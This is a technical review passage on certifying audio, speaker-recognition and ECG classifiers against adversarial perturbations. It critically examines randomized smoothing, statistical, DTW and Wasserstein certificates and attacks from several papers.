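A transcription system can produce an enormous number of sentences, so counting votes for whole sentences doesn't work. *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (Olivier and Raj, 2021) reports that 100 noisy copies of a recording typically produced 100 different transcripts.

They voted on words instead, using ROVER, a 1997 program that combines the output of several transcription systems. ROVER lines up the transcripts by when each word occurs and picks the most common word at each position. It can also leave a position empty, which removes words that only a few transcripts contain.

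The main test used DeepSpeech2, a well-known speech network, on the LibriSpeech collection of read English. The word error rate counts wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words in the correct transcript. Without noise, it was 9.7%. With noise, it was:

| Method | σ = 0.01 | σ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| One noisy copy | 27% | 63% |
| Vote over 100 whole sentences | 27% | 69% |
| ROVER with 16 copies | 20% | 50% |
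| ROVER, after filtering out noise | 14% | 26% |
| ROVER, network trained on noise | 9% | 12% |

Most of the improvement came from training on noise, which by itself reduced the error rates to 11% and 16%.

Olivier and Raj measured attacks by the signal-to-noise ratio, 20·log₁₀(‖x‖/‖δ‖) decibels. A perturbation at 20 decibels has a tenth of the recording's norm, and one at 40 decibels has a hundredth. The attack needed a perturbation at 27 decibels to make the undefended network output a chosen sentence. It needed one at 8 decibels against the noise-trained network with σ = 0.02, which is about nine times as large and clearly audible.

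The defence worked less well when the attacker only wanted to make the transcript wrong. At 25 decibels, which Olivier and Raj consider hard to hear, the error rate was about 60% with the defence and 100% without it. Their claim that the defence is robust to all attacks with inaudible noise is therefore too strong.

They prove a narrower result. For a given sentence s and tolerance k, a transcript is acceptable if its word error rate relative to s is below k. This leaves only two classes, acceptable and unacceptable, so the 2019 theorem applies. If a share p of the transcripts of noisy audio is acceptable, more than half remain acceptable under any perturbation with a norm below σΦ⁻¹(p).

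This guarantee doesn't extend to the sentence that ROVER assembles. Suppose that 51 of 100 transcripts of a ten-word sentence each have one wrong word, and the other 49 all contain the attacker's sentence. If the errors are spread evenly, about five fall at each position, so the correct word gets about 46 votes and the attacker's word gets 49. ROVER outputs the attacker's whole sentence, although most of the transcripts are 90% correct.

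Olivier and Raj didn't compute certificates, because useful ones would take tens of thousands of runs per recording. With the 16 copies they used for voting, the certified radius could be at most 0.0038 for σ = 0.01 and an allowed error of 0.1%. A change of that size, spread evenly over ten seconds of audio at 16,000 samples per second, would alter each sample by about a third of the smallest step in a 16-bit sound file.

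A program that labels every beat in a day-long ECG would face the same problem, since two noisy copies of the recording are unlikely to produce the same list of about 100,000 labels. Voting on each beat separately would be natural, but the certificate would have to cover the labels chosen by the vote.

### Recognising a speaker

A speaker recognition network turns a clip into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for clips of the same voice. To enrol a speaker, the system averages the embeddings of a few clips into a reference point. It then assigns each new clip to the speaker with the nearest reference point. The system can add speakers without retraining the network. A system for recognising rare heart conditions from a few examples could work the same way.

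Korzh, Karimov and colleagues (2024), in *Certification of Speaker Recognition Models to Additive Perturbations*, a paper for the 2025 AAAI conference, smooth the embedding itself. They average the embeddings of many noisy copies to get g(x), find the two nearest reference points c₁ and c₂, and compute

φ = ½ + h/2

where h is the distance from g(x) to the plane halfway between c₁ and c₂. All embeddings and reference points have norm 1, which keeps φ between 0 and 1. The certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(φ), so φ takes the place of the vote share.

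The formula relies on a general property of smoothing that Brau and colleagues describe. For any score between 0 and 1 averaged over Gaussian noise, Φ⁻¹ of the average has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ. Lowering φ to one half, where g(x) reaches the plane, therefore requires a perturbation of norm at least σΦ⁻¹(φ).

However, the published theorem uses only the second-nearest speaker, which isn't enough when there are more than two speakers. Suppose rival A's reference point is 0.5 from c₁ and rival B's is 1.4 from it. A can be second nearest to g(x) with its plane 0.46 away, while B's plane is only 0.18 away. The theorem then gives a radius of 0.61σ, but B's plane supports only 0.23σ, and one can construct a network that switches to B at 0.25σ. A correct program would use the nearest plane among all enrolled speakers.

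The experiments enrolled 1,118 speakers from VoxCeleb, a large collection of celebrity speech, using five clips for each speaker, and tested on three-second clips. Without smoothing, the ECAPA-TDNN network identified 95.0% of speakers correctly and the Pyannote network 88.3%. Certification took about 120 seconds with ECAPA-TDNN and 30 seconds with Pyannote. Korzh and colleagues' method certified slightly more clips at each radius than an earlier method for smoothed embeddings.

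The program's default settings also allow too much statistical error. It estimates the distance to each of the 1,118 reference points and then φ, allowing each estimate a 0.1% chance of failure. By the paper's own formula, the chance that at least one estimate fails is up to 1 − 0.999¹¹¹⁹, or 67%. The real rate is probably far lower because the estimates are cautious, but the guarantee is weak. Reducing the total chance of failure to 0.1% would take only about twice as many samples for the same precision.

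Korzh and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary smoothing by voting gives larger radii than their method. In their method, even if g(x) matches c₁ perfectly and c₂ is at right angles to it, φ is only 0.85 and the radius is 1.05σ, however many copies the program uses. Ordinary smoothing certifies 3.2σ with 10,000 unanimous votes.

Results improved with clip length up to a certain length, then barely changed. A longer clip contains more of the speaker's voice, and a fixed ℓ2 radius is a smaller distortion relative to the whole clip.

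### Why a radius needs a description

Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, point out that audio programs usually process a recording before classifying it, and that smoothing certifies changes at the point where the program adds the noise. They compare three choices:

- Noise on the waveform gives a certificate for changes in the waveform.
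- Noise on calculated features gives a certificate for changes in those features. Their features are the logarithms of the energy in 64 frequency bands.
- Noise on the waveform, followed by clipping or rescaling, gives a certificate for changes in the waveform, but the certified classifier includes the clipping or rescaling.

As with the muscle features, a certificate for these features has no simple equivalent for the waveform, because a tiny change in the sound can greatly change the logarithm of the energy in a nearly silent band.

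The tests compared adding noise to the features with adding it to the waveform, using one-second spoken keywords and five-second environmental sounds, with 10,000 noisy copies per clip. For environmental sounds at σ = 0.02, the program certified 68.4% of clips at a radius above zero with noise on the features, and 65.5% with noise on the waveform. These percentages concern different kinds of change, so the higher one does not show that the first system is more robust.

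With waveform noise at σ = 0.0025, the median radius was 0.007996 for both datasets. That is the largest radius that 10,000 votes can certify, so at least half of the clips had unanimous or nearly unanimous votes, and the median is a poor measure of how the datasets differ. In decibels, the results were 84 for keywords and 91 for environmental sounds. This gap comes entirely from clip length, since the program had scaled all the clips to the same average loudness and the environmental clips were five times as long, which adds 7 decibels.

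Clipping the noisy waveform to the range from −1 to 1 lowered the share of certified keywords from 92.3% to 80.1%. Park and colleagues report that clipping and peak normalisation made the total change to the waveform 230 to 351 times as large as the added noise. Most of this change was damage to the clean recording rather than amplified noise. The published decibel values imply that the waveforms had a root-mean-square level of 1, so clipping at 1 cuts off much of the sound.

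Such a certificate is still valid for the classifier and the clipping together, as Park and colleagues explain. If a device always clips its input, its maker should certify that combination. A problem arises only if the device and the certification program process recordings differently.

### Applying the rules to an ECG

Park and colleagues recommend reporting what the certificate covers, where the program adds noise, how it scales the recording, the radius, the radius relative to the signal, and any processing after it adds the noise. For an ECG, these details change the guarantee considerably.

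The smoothing example used a ten-second ECG, noise of 0.1 millivolts and a radius of 0.25 millivolts. A monitor might filter out frequencies below 0.5 Hz and above 40 Hz, divide by the standard deviation (0.2 millivolts) and pass the result to a network.

| Where the program adds noise | What the radius limits |
|---|---|
| Before the filter | Change in the recorded voltage |
| Between the filter and the division | Change in the filtered voltage |
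| After the division | Change in the normalised values |
| On calculated features | Change in the features |

Adding the noise just after the filter lets the certificate cover large changes that the filter mostly removes. A slow drift of 0.2 millivolts (root mean square) has a norm of 11 millivolts, far outside the radius, but if the filter removes 99% of it, the remaining 0.11 millivolts are covered. The certificate also covers every change of up to 0.25 millivolts in the unfiltered recording, as long as the filter is linear and doesn't amplify any frequency. The disadvantage is that the network receives noise at all frequencies, whereas a filter placed after the noise would remove about three quarters of the noise power.

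An attacker who alters a recording also alters its standard deviation s. But normalisation gives every recording the same norm, √d, and a small perturbation can turn the recording's direction by only a small angle. If R is the radius in normalised units, the certificate covers any voltage change with a norm of up to

s · R · √(1 − R²/4d)

For R = 1.23 and d = 3,000, the square root is 0.9999, so the attacker gains almost nothing by changing s. The radius in volts still varies with the patient's s, so a study that reports R should also report the range of s.

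If the program adds noise first and then divides by the standard deviation of the noisy copy, the noise increases the divisor from 0.2 to 0.22 millivolts, and every heartbeat shrinks by about 11%. The certificate is valid if the monitor processes recordings the same way, but the network has to learn from recordings shrunk by the same amount.

The radius is 33 decibels below the signal. That figure depends mostly on the tall main spikes, so it is a poor guide to the small waves that matter for a diagnosis. A P wave 0.1 millivolts high and 0.1 seconds long has a norm of about 0.39 millivolts, and ten of them have a norm of 1.2 millivolts. An attacker limited to a norm of 0.25 millivolts can't erase even one P wave, so this certificate doesn't require the classifier to ignore missing P waves. For ECGs, comparing the radius with the norm of the smallest wave a diagnosis relies on would be more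 informative than stating it in decibels.

### Images, speech and physiological signals side by side

Decibels still allow a rough comparison between fields, with lower values meaning stronger certificates. The best median for keywords is 66 dB. An ImageNet radius of 0.5 corresponds to about 46 dB if pixel values have a standard deviation of a quarter of the brightness scale. The ECG example has the lowest value, 33 dB, but this assumes that all 1,000 votes agree, which only a test on real ECGs could confirm.

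| | Images | Speech and other sounds | Heart, muscle and brain signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can judge a change | Almost anyone | Most listeners | Trained readers; often nobody looks |
| Usual distance | ℓ2 or ℓ∞ on pixel values | ℓ2 on the waveform, often in decibels | ℓ2 or ℓ∞, usually after normalisation |
| Best certificate | ImageNet: 74% at radius 0.5 by smoothing; 41% at 0.14 in one run | Keywords: 92% at some radius above zero; transcription: none computed | EMG features: Lipschitz constant of 0.87, without certified accuracy; EEG: 0% certified at 0.05 |
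| Data in these studies | Over a million photographs, plus generated ones for some networks | LibriSpeech: 960 hours; VoxCeleb2: 1.1 million clips | 8,528 ECGs; EEG from nine people |
| Cost per certificate | About 10,000 runs, or one run of a very large network | About 10,000 runs for a keyword; 30–120 seconds for a speaker | One run with a Lipschitz bound; usually 1,000 or more with smoothing |

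## Distances designed for signals, 2022–2023

In 2022 and 2023, three papers replaced the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms with distances meant to suit signals: differences in summary statistics, dynamic time warping (DTW) and Wasserstein distance. All three distances led to effective attacks, but none produced a strong certificate for a signal classifier. The certificate for summary statistics doesn't prove the guarantee claimed for it. The DTW paper offers only an empirical defence, and a Wasserstein certificate borrowed from image research helped little in tests on ECGs.

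### Other classes within reach of an attack

One argument against norms is that signals from different classes can lie close together. In *Adversarial Framework with Certified Robustness for Time-Series Domain via Statistical Features*, Belkhouja and Doppa (2022) found chlorine sensor recordings from different classes that were at most 0.3 apart in the ℓ2 norm, about as far as a standard gradient attack moved recordings. In HAPT, a set of motion recordings, many pairs with different labels differed by less than 1.5 at every sample, while another attack changed several recordings by 1.5 or more.

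*Dynamic Time Warping based Adversarial Framework for Time-Series Domain* (Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa, 2022) reports a similar result for WISDM, a dataset of accelerometer recordings of six everyday activities. Some recordings of different activities were within an ℓ2 distance of 2 of each other, but standard attacks needed a perturbation limit of at least 2 to succeed on more than 70% of recordings.

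Close pairs of recordings from different classes limit certificates too. If two such recordings are 0.3 apart and a classifier gets both right, their certified regions can't overlap, so the two radii add up to at most 0.3. This may be one reason ordinary smoothing did poorly on the chlorine data in Dong and colleagues' tests, but neither paper reports how many such pairs there are. A few would limit the radii for the recordings involved without making the norm useless for the rest.

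### Comparing signals by their statistics

Belkhouja and Doppa's method, TSA-STAT, compares a few statistics of each channel: the mean, the standard deviation, the root mean square, and either skewness (how lopsided the values are) or kurtosis (how extreme the outliers are). An altered signal x′ counts as similar to x if

|Sᵢ(x′) − Sᵢ(x)| ≤ εᵢ

for every statistic Sᵢ in every channel. They started with nine candidates and dropped those that gradient descent had trouble keeping close to their original values. The final list therefore reflects what was easy to optimise, and may have little to do with what distinguishes one class from another.

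The crude heartbeat model from earlier has a mean of 0.1 millivolts, a standard deviation of 0.3 millivolts and a skewness of 2.7. Delaying every pulse by a tenth of a second changes none of these, so the delay doesn't affect this distance, which is an advantage over the norms.

Moving the 30 pulses to irregular intervals doesn't change TSA-STAT's statistics either. *Statistical comparisons of time-series feature sets on classification tasks* (2026) points out that the mean and variance ignore the order of the samples, and the same is true of TSA-STAT's other statistics. Irregular intervals are a main sign of atrial fibrillation, but a certificate for this distance, even with a radius of zero, would require the classifier to give the regular and irregular rhythms the same label.

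TSA-STAT attacks a classifier by transforming the signal with a polynomial, x′ = a₀ + a₁x + a₂x², with separate coefficients for each sample. Gradient descent adjusts the coefficients to produce the wrong class while keeping the signal's statistics close to their original values. Adding a suitable a₀ can already turn a single recording into any other signal, so the polynomial can't reach more adversarial examples for that recording than additive perturbations do, although Belkhouja and Doppa present a proof that it does. The polynomial can help when an attacker fixes the coefficients in advance and applies them to many recordings.

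The attacks succeeded at least 70% of the time in most tests on WISDM and HAPT. Against a type of network that the attacker had not used, their success rates ranged from 6% on pen movements to 89% on a simulated dataset. Training on the attacks improved accuracy on unaltered recordings in some cases, for example from 83% to 96% for one network on the chlorine data.

### The TSA-STAT certificate

The certificate starts with the mean. The program needs a shift μ, with one number per channel, and a covariance matrix Σ that describes the strength of the noise in each channel and how the channels' noise varies together. It then does the following:

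1. It adds noise with mean zero to the recording x, classifies the result, and repeats this 1,000 or 5,000 times.
2. It does the same with noise whose mean is μ.
3. If the most common answers differ, it declines to certify.
4. If all the votes under the shifted noise agree, it returns the largest number in μ as the bound δ.
5. Otherwise, it calculates δ from the two largest vote shares under the shifted noise, p₁ and p₂.

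The calculation in the last step is

δ² = max over α of (2 / (α·s)) · K(α)

K(α) = −ln(1 − p₁ − p₂ + 2·(½(p₁^(1−α) + p₂^(1−α)))^(1/(1−α)))

where s is the sum of all the entries in Σ. K(α) is the smallest Rényi divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, that could put another class in the lead.

On WISDM, about 28% of test recordings had a bound δ of at least 1. Belkhouja and Doppa say this bound guarantees that the network gives the same answer for every altered signal whose channel means are within δ of the original's.

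Their theorem doesn't show this. It compares the votes for x plus noise with the votes for x plus shifted noise, and the proof in the appendix covers no other signal. At best, it could show that raising or lowering each channel by a constant of up to δ leaves the most common answer unchanged. If the guarantee were true, any network with a bound for the model heartbeat would have to give the same label to a flat line at 0.1 millivolts, which has the same mean.

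The problem is even plainer with normalised data. Several of the test datasets are in the UCR archive, and *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) explains that its older series already have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. In a single-channel dataset like that, every recording has the same mean, whatever its class, so one valid certificate would imply that the network gives them all the same label.

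The formula also wrongly makes the radius shrink as noise increases. TSA-STAT builds on a certificate from *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2018), in which the squared radius is proportional to the noise variance. In Cohen and colleagues' version, more noise also gives a larger radius for the same votes. Belkhouja and Doppa divide by the noise instead because their expression for the divergence between two Gaussian distributions contains Σ where it should contain its inverse.

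This makes a large difference at the noise levels they used. If three channels have independent noise with a variance of 0.1 each and the votes split 90 to 10, the published formula gives a bound of 1.9. With the inverse included, it gives 0.19.

Oddly, Step 4 can also give a recording with unanimous votes a smaller bound than one with split votes. The WISDM test used a shift of 0.01, so the published procedure gives a recording with unanimous votes a bound of 0.01. Every bound of 1 or more must therefore belong to a recording with split votes.

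A further lemma extends the bound from the mean to the other statistics, but limiting the mean does not limit the standard deviation. For example, doubling a signal with mean zero doubles its standard deviation without changing its mean.

A corrected version could still certify a classifier against a constant offset in each channel, such as an error in an amplifier's zero level, but a monitor that subtracts each recording's mean already ignores such offsets.

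### Dynamic time warping by hand

Dynamic time warping (DTW) stretches two signals x and z to fit each other. It pairs each sample of x with one or more samples of z, keeping the samples in time order, and adds up the differences within the pairs. The DTW distance is the lowest total over all such alignments.

A program finds it by filling in a table. Let C(i, j) be the lowest cost of aligning the first i samples of x with the first j samples of z. Then

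C(i, j) = |xᵢ − zⱼ| + min(C(i−1, j), C(i, j−1), C(i−1, j−1))

For example, let x = (0, 2, 0, 0) and z = (0, 0, 3, 0). The pulse in z is slightly taller and comes one sample later.

| | z₁ = 0 | z₂ = 0 | z₃ = 3 | z₄ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| x₂ = 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| x₃ = 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| x₄ = 0 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 1 |

The 1 in the second row is |2 − 3| plus the smallest of the entries above (3), to the left (2) and diagonally above left (0). The DTW distance is the bottom right entry, which is also 1. The best alignment pairs the first zero of x with both leading zeros of z, then the two pulses with each other, then the remaining zeros. Without stretching, the differences add up to 5.

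Only the difference in height adds to the DTW distance; the delay does not. Stretching the flat sections between pulses by different amounts also adds nothing, so the regular and irregular versions of the model heartbeat are again at distance zero. Nor does doubling a pulse's width increase the distance. Real ECGs have small waves between the main spikes, so uneven stretching adds more to the distance, but DTW is still not very sensitive to timing. Some versions limit how far apart in time two paired samples can be. A limit of 50 milliseconds, for instance, would allow a small delay without increasing the distance, but a beat that came half a second early would increase it.

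A constant offset, by contrast, still produces a large distance. Raising a flat line by 0.01 millivolts adds at least 0.01 to the distance for every sample, because stretching can't reduce the difference.

DTW also violates the triangle inequality, which proofs about norms often use. Under a norm, the distance from A to C is never more than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. For A = (0, 1, 1), B = (0, 0, 1) and C = (0, 0, 2), the DTW distance is 0 from A to B and 1 from B to C, but 2 from A to C. A proof therefore can't bound the DTW distance between two signals by adding up their distances to a third.

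### An attack along a fixed alignment

Belkhouja and colleagues built an attack called DTW-AR that limits the DTW distance between the original and altered signals. The obvious approach would recalculate the best alignment at every step of gradient descent, filling in nine million table entries per step for a 3,000-sample ECG.

DTW-AR picks a random alignment at the start and keeps it. The total distance along any alignment is at least the DTW distance, so keeping this total below the limit also keeps the DTW distance below it. Each step then involves only 3,000 to 5,999 pairs. Different alignments lead to different adversarial examples, though the program avoids extreme alignments because they visibly distort the signal. Another term in the loss rewards a large Euclidean distance, which steers the search away from examples that ordinary attacks would find. The attack always succeeded against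 an undefended network whose parameters the attacker knew.

Belkhouja and colleagues argue that dynamic time warping (DTW) suits time series better than Euclidean distance because it places signals of the same class closer together. They also prove that, at the same numerical limit, the DTW region contains the whole Euclidean region, because DTW can always align signals without stretching them. Any recording from another class inside the Euclidean region is therefore also inside the DTW region. DTW solves the problem of close pairs from different classes only if attacks succeed at a much smaller limit.

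Their own results raise doubts about how well DTW separates classes. In one test, a simple program gave each recording the label of its nearest training example by DTW distance:

| Dataset | Nearest example by DTW | Ordinary network | Network trained on DTW-AR | The same network on attacked recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AtrialFibrillation | 38% | 40% | 42% | 82% |
| Epilepsy | 56% | 95% | 98% | 96% |
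| ERing | 85% | 94% | 96% | 99% |
| Heartbeat | 63% | 70% | 75% | 96% |
| RacketSports | 75% | 86% | 86% | 92% |

On the Epilepsy data, a recording's nearest neighbor under dynamic time warping (DTW) had the wrong label 44% of the time, although a network could tell the classes apart almost perfectly.

The empirical defence is to train the network on DTW-AR's adversarial examples. This improved accuracy on unaltered recordings for four of the five datasets and left it unchanged for the fifth. Networks trained instead on randomly warped copies classified only 20–52% of the attacked recordings correctly.

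The high accuracies in the last column can't come from a test against an attacker who knows the retrained network. Such an attacker could leave a recording unaltered whenever the network already gets it wrong, so accuracy under attack could never exceed accuracy on unaltered recordings. For AtrialFibrillation, accuracy is 82% under attack and 42% on unaltered recordings. Belkhouja and colleagues say that for a similar test they used examples that had fooled the original network, so these results probably show only that the retrained network resists old attacks.

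### Wasserstein distance

Wasserstein distance treats a signal as a row of piles of sand, one for each sample. The distance between two signals is the least work needed to turn one row into the other, where work is the amount of sand multiplied by how far it moves. For signals with the same total, it is easy to calculate from their running totals:

W(u, v) = |u₁ − v₁| + |(u₁ + u₂) − (v₁ + v₂)| + … + |(u₁ + … + u_d) − (v₁ + … + v_d)|

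If u = (0, 1, 0, 0) and v = (0, 0, 1, 0), the running totals are (0, 1, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 1, 1). They differ by 1 in one place, so the distance is 1, which corresponds to moving one unit by one sample.

The following figures compare the distances for an eight-sample signal that is zero except for a pulse of height 1 at the third sample. For Wasserstein distance, both signals are scaled to sum to 1.

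| Change | ℓ2 norm | Largest change in mean or standard deviation | DTW | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulse one sample later | 1.41 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Pulse three samples later | 1.41 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Pulse twice as high | 1 | 0.33 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 added to every sample | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.8 | 1 |

Only Wasserstein distance increases with the length of a delay, which makes it attractive for signals in which timing matters. But scaling the signals completely hides changes in height, and a small offset produces as large a distance as moving the whole pulse.

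The signals are scaled because optimal transport requires nonnegative values with equal totals. ECG voltages fall below zero, and an attacker can change their total. Researchers who compare earthquake recordings face the same problem. *Seismic Inversion and the Data Normalization for Optimal Transport* (2018) describes splitting each signal into its positive and negative parts and scaling them.

Negative values are the easier problem. *Optimal Transport Based Seismic Inversion* (2020) notes that adding the same amount to both signals leaves the basic Wasserstein distance unchanged, so one can raise two signals with equal totals until neither is negative. *A Wasserstein norm for signed measures, with application to nonlocal transport equation* (2019) extends the distance to signals with negative values and different totals.

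Thorpe, Park and colleagues (2016), in *A Transportation L^p Distance for Signal Analysis*, present a distance that penalizes both shifts in time and changes in value. It works with negative values and several channels. This is close to what an ECG certificate needs, but they used the distance to compare and classify signals, not to certify a classifier.

### The Wasserstein attack on ECGs

Wang, Xiong and Lou (2023), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data*, adapted projected gradient descent to limit perturbations by Wasserstein distance. After each step that raises the network's loss, the attack clips the perturbation to an ℓ∞ limit, then uses gradient descent to reduce the Wasserstein distance until it is also within its limit.

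They apply the running-total formula to ECGs but don't explain how they make the signals' overall totals equal. If those totals differ, the distance depends on where the change happens. In a 96-sample recording, a spike added at the first sample raises all 96 running totals, while the same spike at the last sample raises only one, so the formula gives a distance 96 times as large for the first spike.

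Wang and colleagues attacked four types of network. Their highest success rates were 100% on the ECG5000 dataset, 74% on ECGFiveDays and 62% on ECG200. Success sometimes fell when they loosened the limits, so the search must have missed some adversarial examples.

Results on two of these datasets are weak evidence about diagnosis. ECGFiveDays comes from one 67-year-old man, and its two classes are the dates of the recordings. ECG200 separates normal heartbeats from heart attacks, but *Statistical comparisons of time-series feature sets on classification tasks* reports that, because of a normalisation mistake, the sum of the squared values alone identifies the class perfectly. The networks classified only 83–92% of its recordings correctly, so they hadn't fully learned this shortcut, but they may have partly relied on it.

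Wang and colleagues judged from plots, without asking clinicians, that their examples are more natural than those from ordinary attacks. There is good reason to doubt that Wasserstein distance measures what people see. If 10 microvolts are added to every odd sample of a 3,000-sample ECG and subtracted from every even one, the running total of the change alternates between 10 and 0, so the distance is 1,500 × 10 = 15,000. If 10 microvolts are instead added throughout the first half and subtracted throughout the second, the running total climbs to 15,000 and returns to zero, and the distance is 22.5 million.

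The two changes have the same ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, but the jagged one is 1,500 times smaller in Wasserstein distance. Clinicians in Han and colleagues' study found jagged changes much easier to spot than smooth ones. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, two altered ECGs were both 0.99 from the original, but the one without ℓ∞ clipping was visibly more distorted. Clipping may explain much of why their examples look natural.

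### Smoothing the running totals

Image researchers already had a certificate for this distance. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Wasserstein Smoothing*, describe the difference between two images as a set of flows between neighbouring pixels. In a signal, the flow fᵢ moves an amount from sample i to sample i + 1, so

x′ᵢ = xᵢ + fᵢ₋₁ − fᵢ

For two signals with the same total, only one set of flows turns one into the other, and the sum of their absolute values is exactly the Wasserstein distance. A limit on the Wasserstein distance is therefore a limit on the ℓ1 norm (the sum of absolute values) of the flows, for which a smoothing certificate already existed. The program adds random noise to the flows instead of the samples. The noise follows a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a bell curve. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the leading class has a share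 p of the votes, the certified radius is

ρ = (σ / 2√2) · ln(p / (1 − p))

Adding noise to the flows distorts the signal less than adding it to the samples, because each flow subtracts from one sample the same amount it adds to its neighbour. The total over 30 consecutive samples, about the length of a P wave, therefore changes only through the flows at the two ends. The noise variance of that total is 2σ², compared with 30σ² if each sample gets independent noise.

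On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi certified half of the images at a radius of 0.0132 or more, with 98% accuracy. The best median radius from adding noise directly to the pixels was 0.0062. Each image has a total brightness of 1, so a radius of 0.0132 covers moving about 1.3% of the brightness by one pixel. On the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, the best median radius was 0.0002. The smoothed digit classifier resisted attacks about a hundred times larger than its certified radius, so either the certificate greatly understates the classifier's robustness or the attacks were weak.

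Wang and colleagues applied the smoothing method to ECGs, using 100 noisy copies of each recording. On adversarial examples that had already fooled the network, it restored some correct answers for small perturbations but helped little beyond a Wasserstein distance of 0.06. With the looser of two ℓ∞ limits, it helped very little at any distance. They concluded that signals need their own certificate.

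Their certified accuracy is harder to interpret. With σ = 0.01, they report 100% certified accuracy at radii below 0.01, although none of the networks they list classifies every recording correctly. They also report results for radii of 0.1 and above, but at 95% confidence, 100 unanimous votes support a radius of only 0.012, and a radius of 0.1 would require about six trillion unanimous votes. They do not mention allowing for sampling error.

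A radius of 0.012 is too small to cover a one-sample delay (3.3 milliseconds) in a single pulse of a heartbeat recording. If the model recording is scaled to a total of 1, each of its 30 pulses contains 0.033, so delaying one pulse by one sample is a distance of 0.033. Delaying the whole recording by one sample is a distance of 1.

Two changes would make the method more suitable for signals. First, the program could subtract the mean from each recording, so that every recording sums to zero. The proof for flows doesn't need positive values, so the certificate would then hold for ordinary voltages without scaling them to a total of 1. Second, the program could use a better formula from Li and colleagues, which gives a radius of 0.020 instead of 0.012 from the same 100 unanimous votes. Certifying long delays would still take far more noise, and only a test on real recordings could show whether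 a classifier can read an ECG through it.

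## A certificate under time warping, 2026

The first certificate based on dynamic time warping (DTW) covers only signals that an ordinary ℓ2 certificate already covers, and its published radii are too large. Shijie Liu, Tansu Alpcan and colleagues describe it in *Fortifying Time Series*, which appeared at the NeurIPS conference in December 2025 and as a preprint in May 2026. The method is for anomaly detectors, programs that score each stretch of a recording and raise an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold γ. An attacker may want to hide a real anomaly or set off a false alarm.

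### Smoothing a score

Ordinary randomized smoothing counts votes for classes, but an anomaly score can be any number. A program could instead average the scores of many noisy copies, though a bound on the average has to allow for the most extreme score the detector could produce. If scores can range from 0 to 1,000 and the average is 5, the proof can guarantee only that a perturbation of norm σ won't raise the average above about 57.

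Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, ran into this problem when they certified programs that locate objects in photographs. They replaced the average with a percentile. Let h_p(x) be the score that a share p of the noisy copies of x do not exceed. Then for every perturbation δ with a norm below r,

h_a(x) ≤ h_p(x + δ) ≤ h_b(x), where a = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ) and b = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ)

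For the median (p = 0.5) and r = σ, a is 0.16 and b is 0.84. A perturbation of norm σ therefore can't raise the median score above the 84th percentile of the scores for the unaltered recording, however extreme the remaining 16% are.

Liu, Alpcan and colleagues make 1,000 noisy copies of the input with σ = 0.5, pass each through a denoiser and then the detector, and take the median score. If the median is below the threshold γ, the program finds the highest percentile b at which the score is no greater than γ. The certified ℓ2 radius is then r = σΦ⁻¹(b). For example, if 97.7% of the scores are below γ, r is 0.5 × 2 = 1.

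With the median and a fixed threshold, this is the 2019 method, with the same radius. The median exceeds γ exactly when more than half of the noisy copies would raise an alarm, so the smoothed detector takes a majority vote between "alarm" and "no alarm".

### From an ℓ2 radius to a DTW radius

Liu, Alpcan and colleagues use a version of DTW that adds up the squared differences between paired samples and takes the square root of the lowest total. It pairs only samples that are at most w positions apart, with w = 4 by default.

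The Keogh lower bound is quick to compute and never exceeds the DTW distance. For each time i, let Uᵢ and Lᵢ be the highest and lowest values of x within w samples of i. These values form an envelope around x. Each sample x′ᵢ of an altered signal has to pair with a sample of x within w samples of i, so if x′ᵢ lies outside the envelope, the pair's squared cost is at least the square of the distance from x′ᵢ to the envelope. The bound is the square root of the sum of these squares.

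Suppose that every signal more than r from x in the ℓ2 norm has a Keogh bound of at least e. Any signal whose DTW distance from x is below e must then lie within r of x. The ℓ2 certificate guarantees that the detector's output does not change there, so e is a certified DTW radius.

To find e, the program needs to know how far a signal can move without leaving the envelope:

- Δᵢ is the larger of Uᵢ − xᵢ and xᵢ − Lᵢ, the furthest that sample i can move inside the envelope.
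- R = √(Δ₁² + … + Δ_d²) is the ℓ2 size of all these movements together.
- M is the largest single Δᵢ.

If r is no greater than R, a signal can reach the edge of the ℓ2 certificate while staying inside the envelope. Its Keogh bound is zero, so the method gives no certificate. If r is greater than R, the published radius is

e = √(M² + r² − R²) − M

For a flat line, R and M are zero and e equals r.

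Every signal within a valid DTW radius is also within the ℓ2 radius, so the method restates the ℓ2 guarantee in terms of DTW without extending it. The certificate therefore can't cover a harmless delay that causes a large change in the ℓ2 norm, although such delays are the usual argument for using DTW.

### Why a heartbeat makes R large

If a signal is flat except for a spike of height h at one sample, and w = 4, the spike can drop by h without leaving the envelope, and each of the four samples on either side can rise by h. Nine samples therefore have Δᵢ = h, and R = √(9h²) = 3h. For a triangular spike that rises over five samples and falls over five, R is about 2.7h.

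With σ = 0.5, an allowed error of 0.1% and 1,000 noisy copies, r can't exceed 1.23, so a window containing a single-sample spike taller than 0.41 can't be certified. The main spike of an ECG is much taller. If it rises 1 millivolt above the baseline and the recording's standard deviation is 0.2 millivolts, its height is 5 in normalised units, and the triangular version has an R of about 13. Certifying that window would require noise more than five times as large as the ECG's standard deviation.

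The smaller waves are easier to certify. A P wave 0.1 millivolts high and 0.1 seconds long, recorded at 250 samples per second, has an R of about 0.8. A window that contains only a P wave can therefore have a certificate if nearly all the votes agree.

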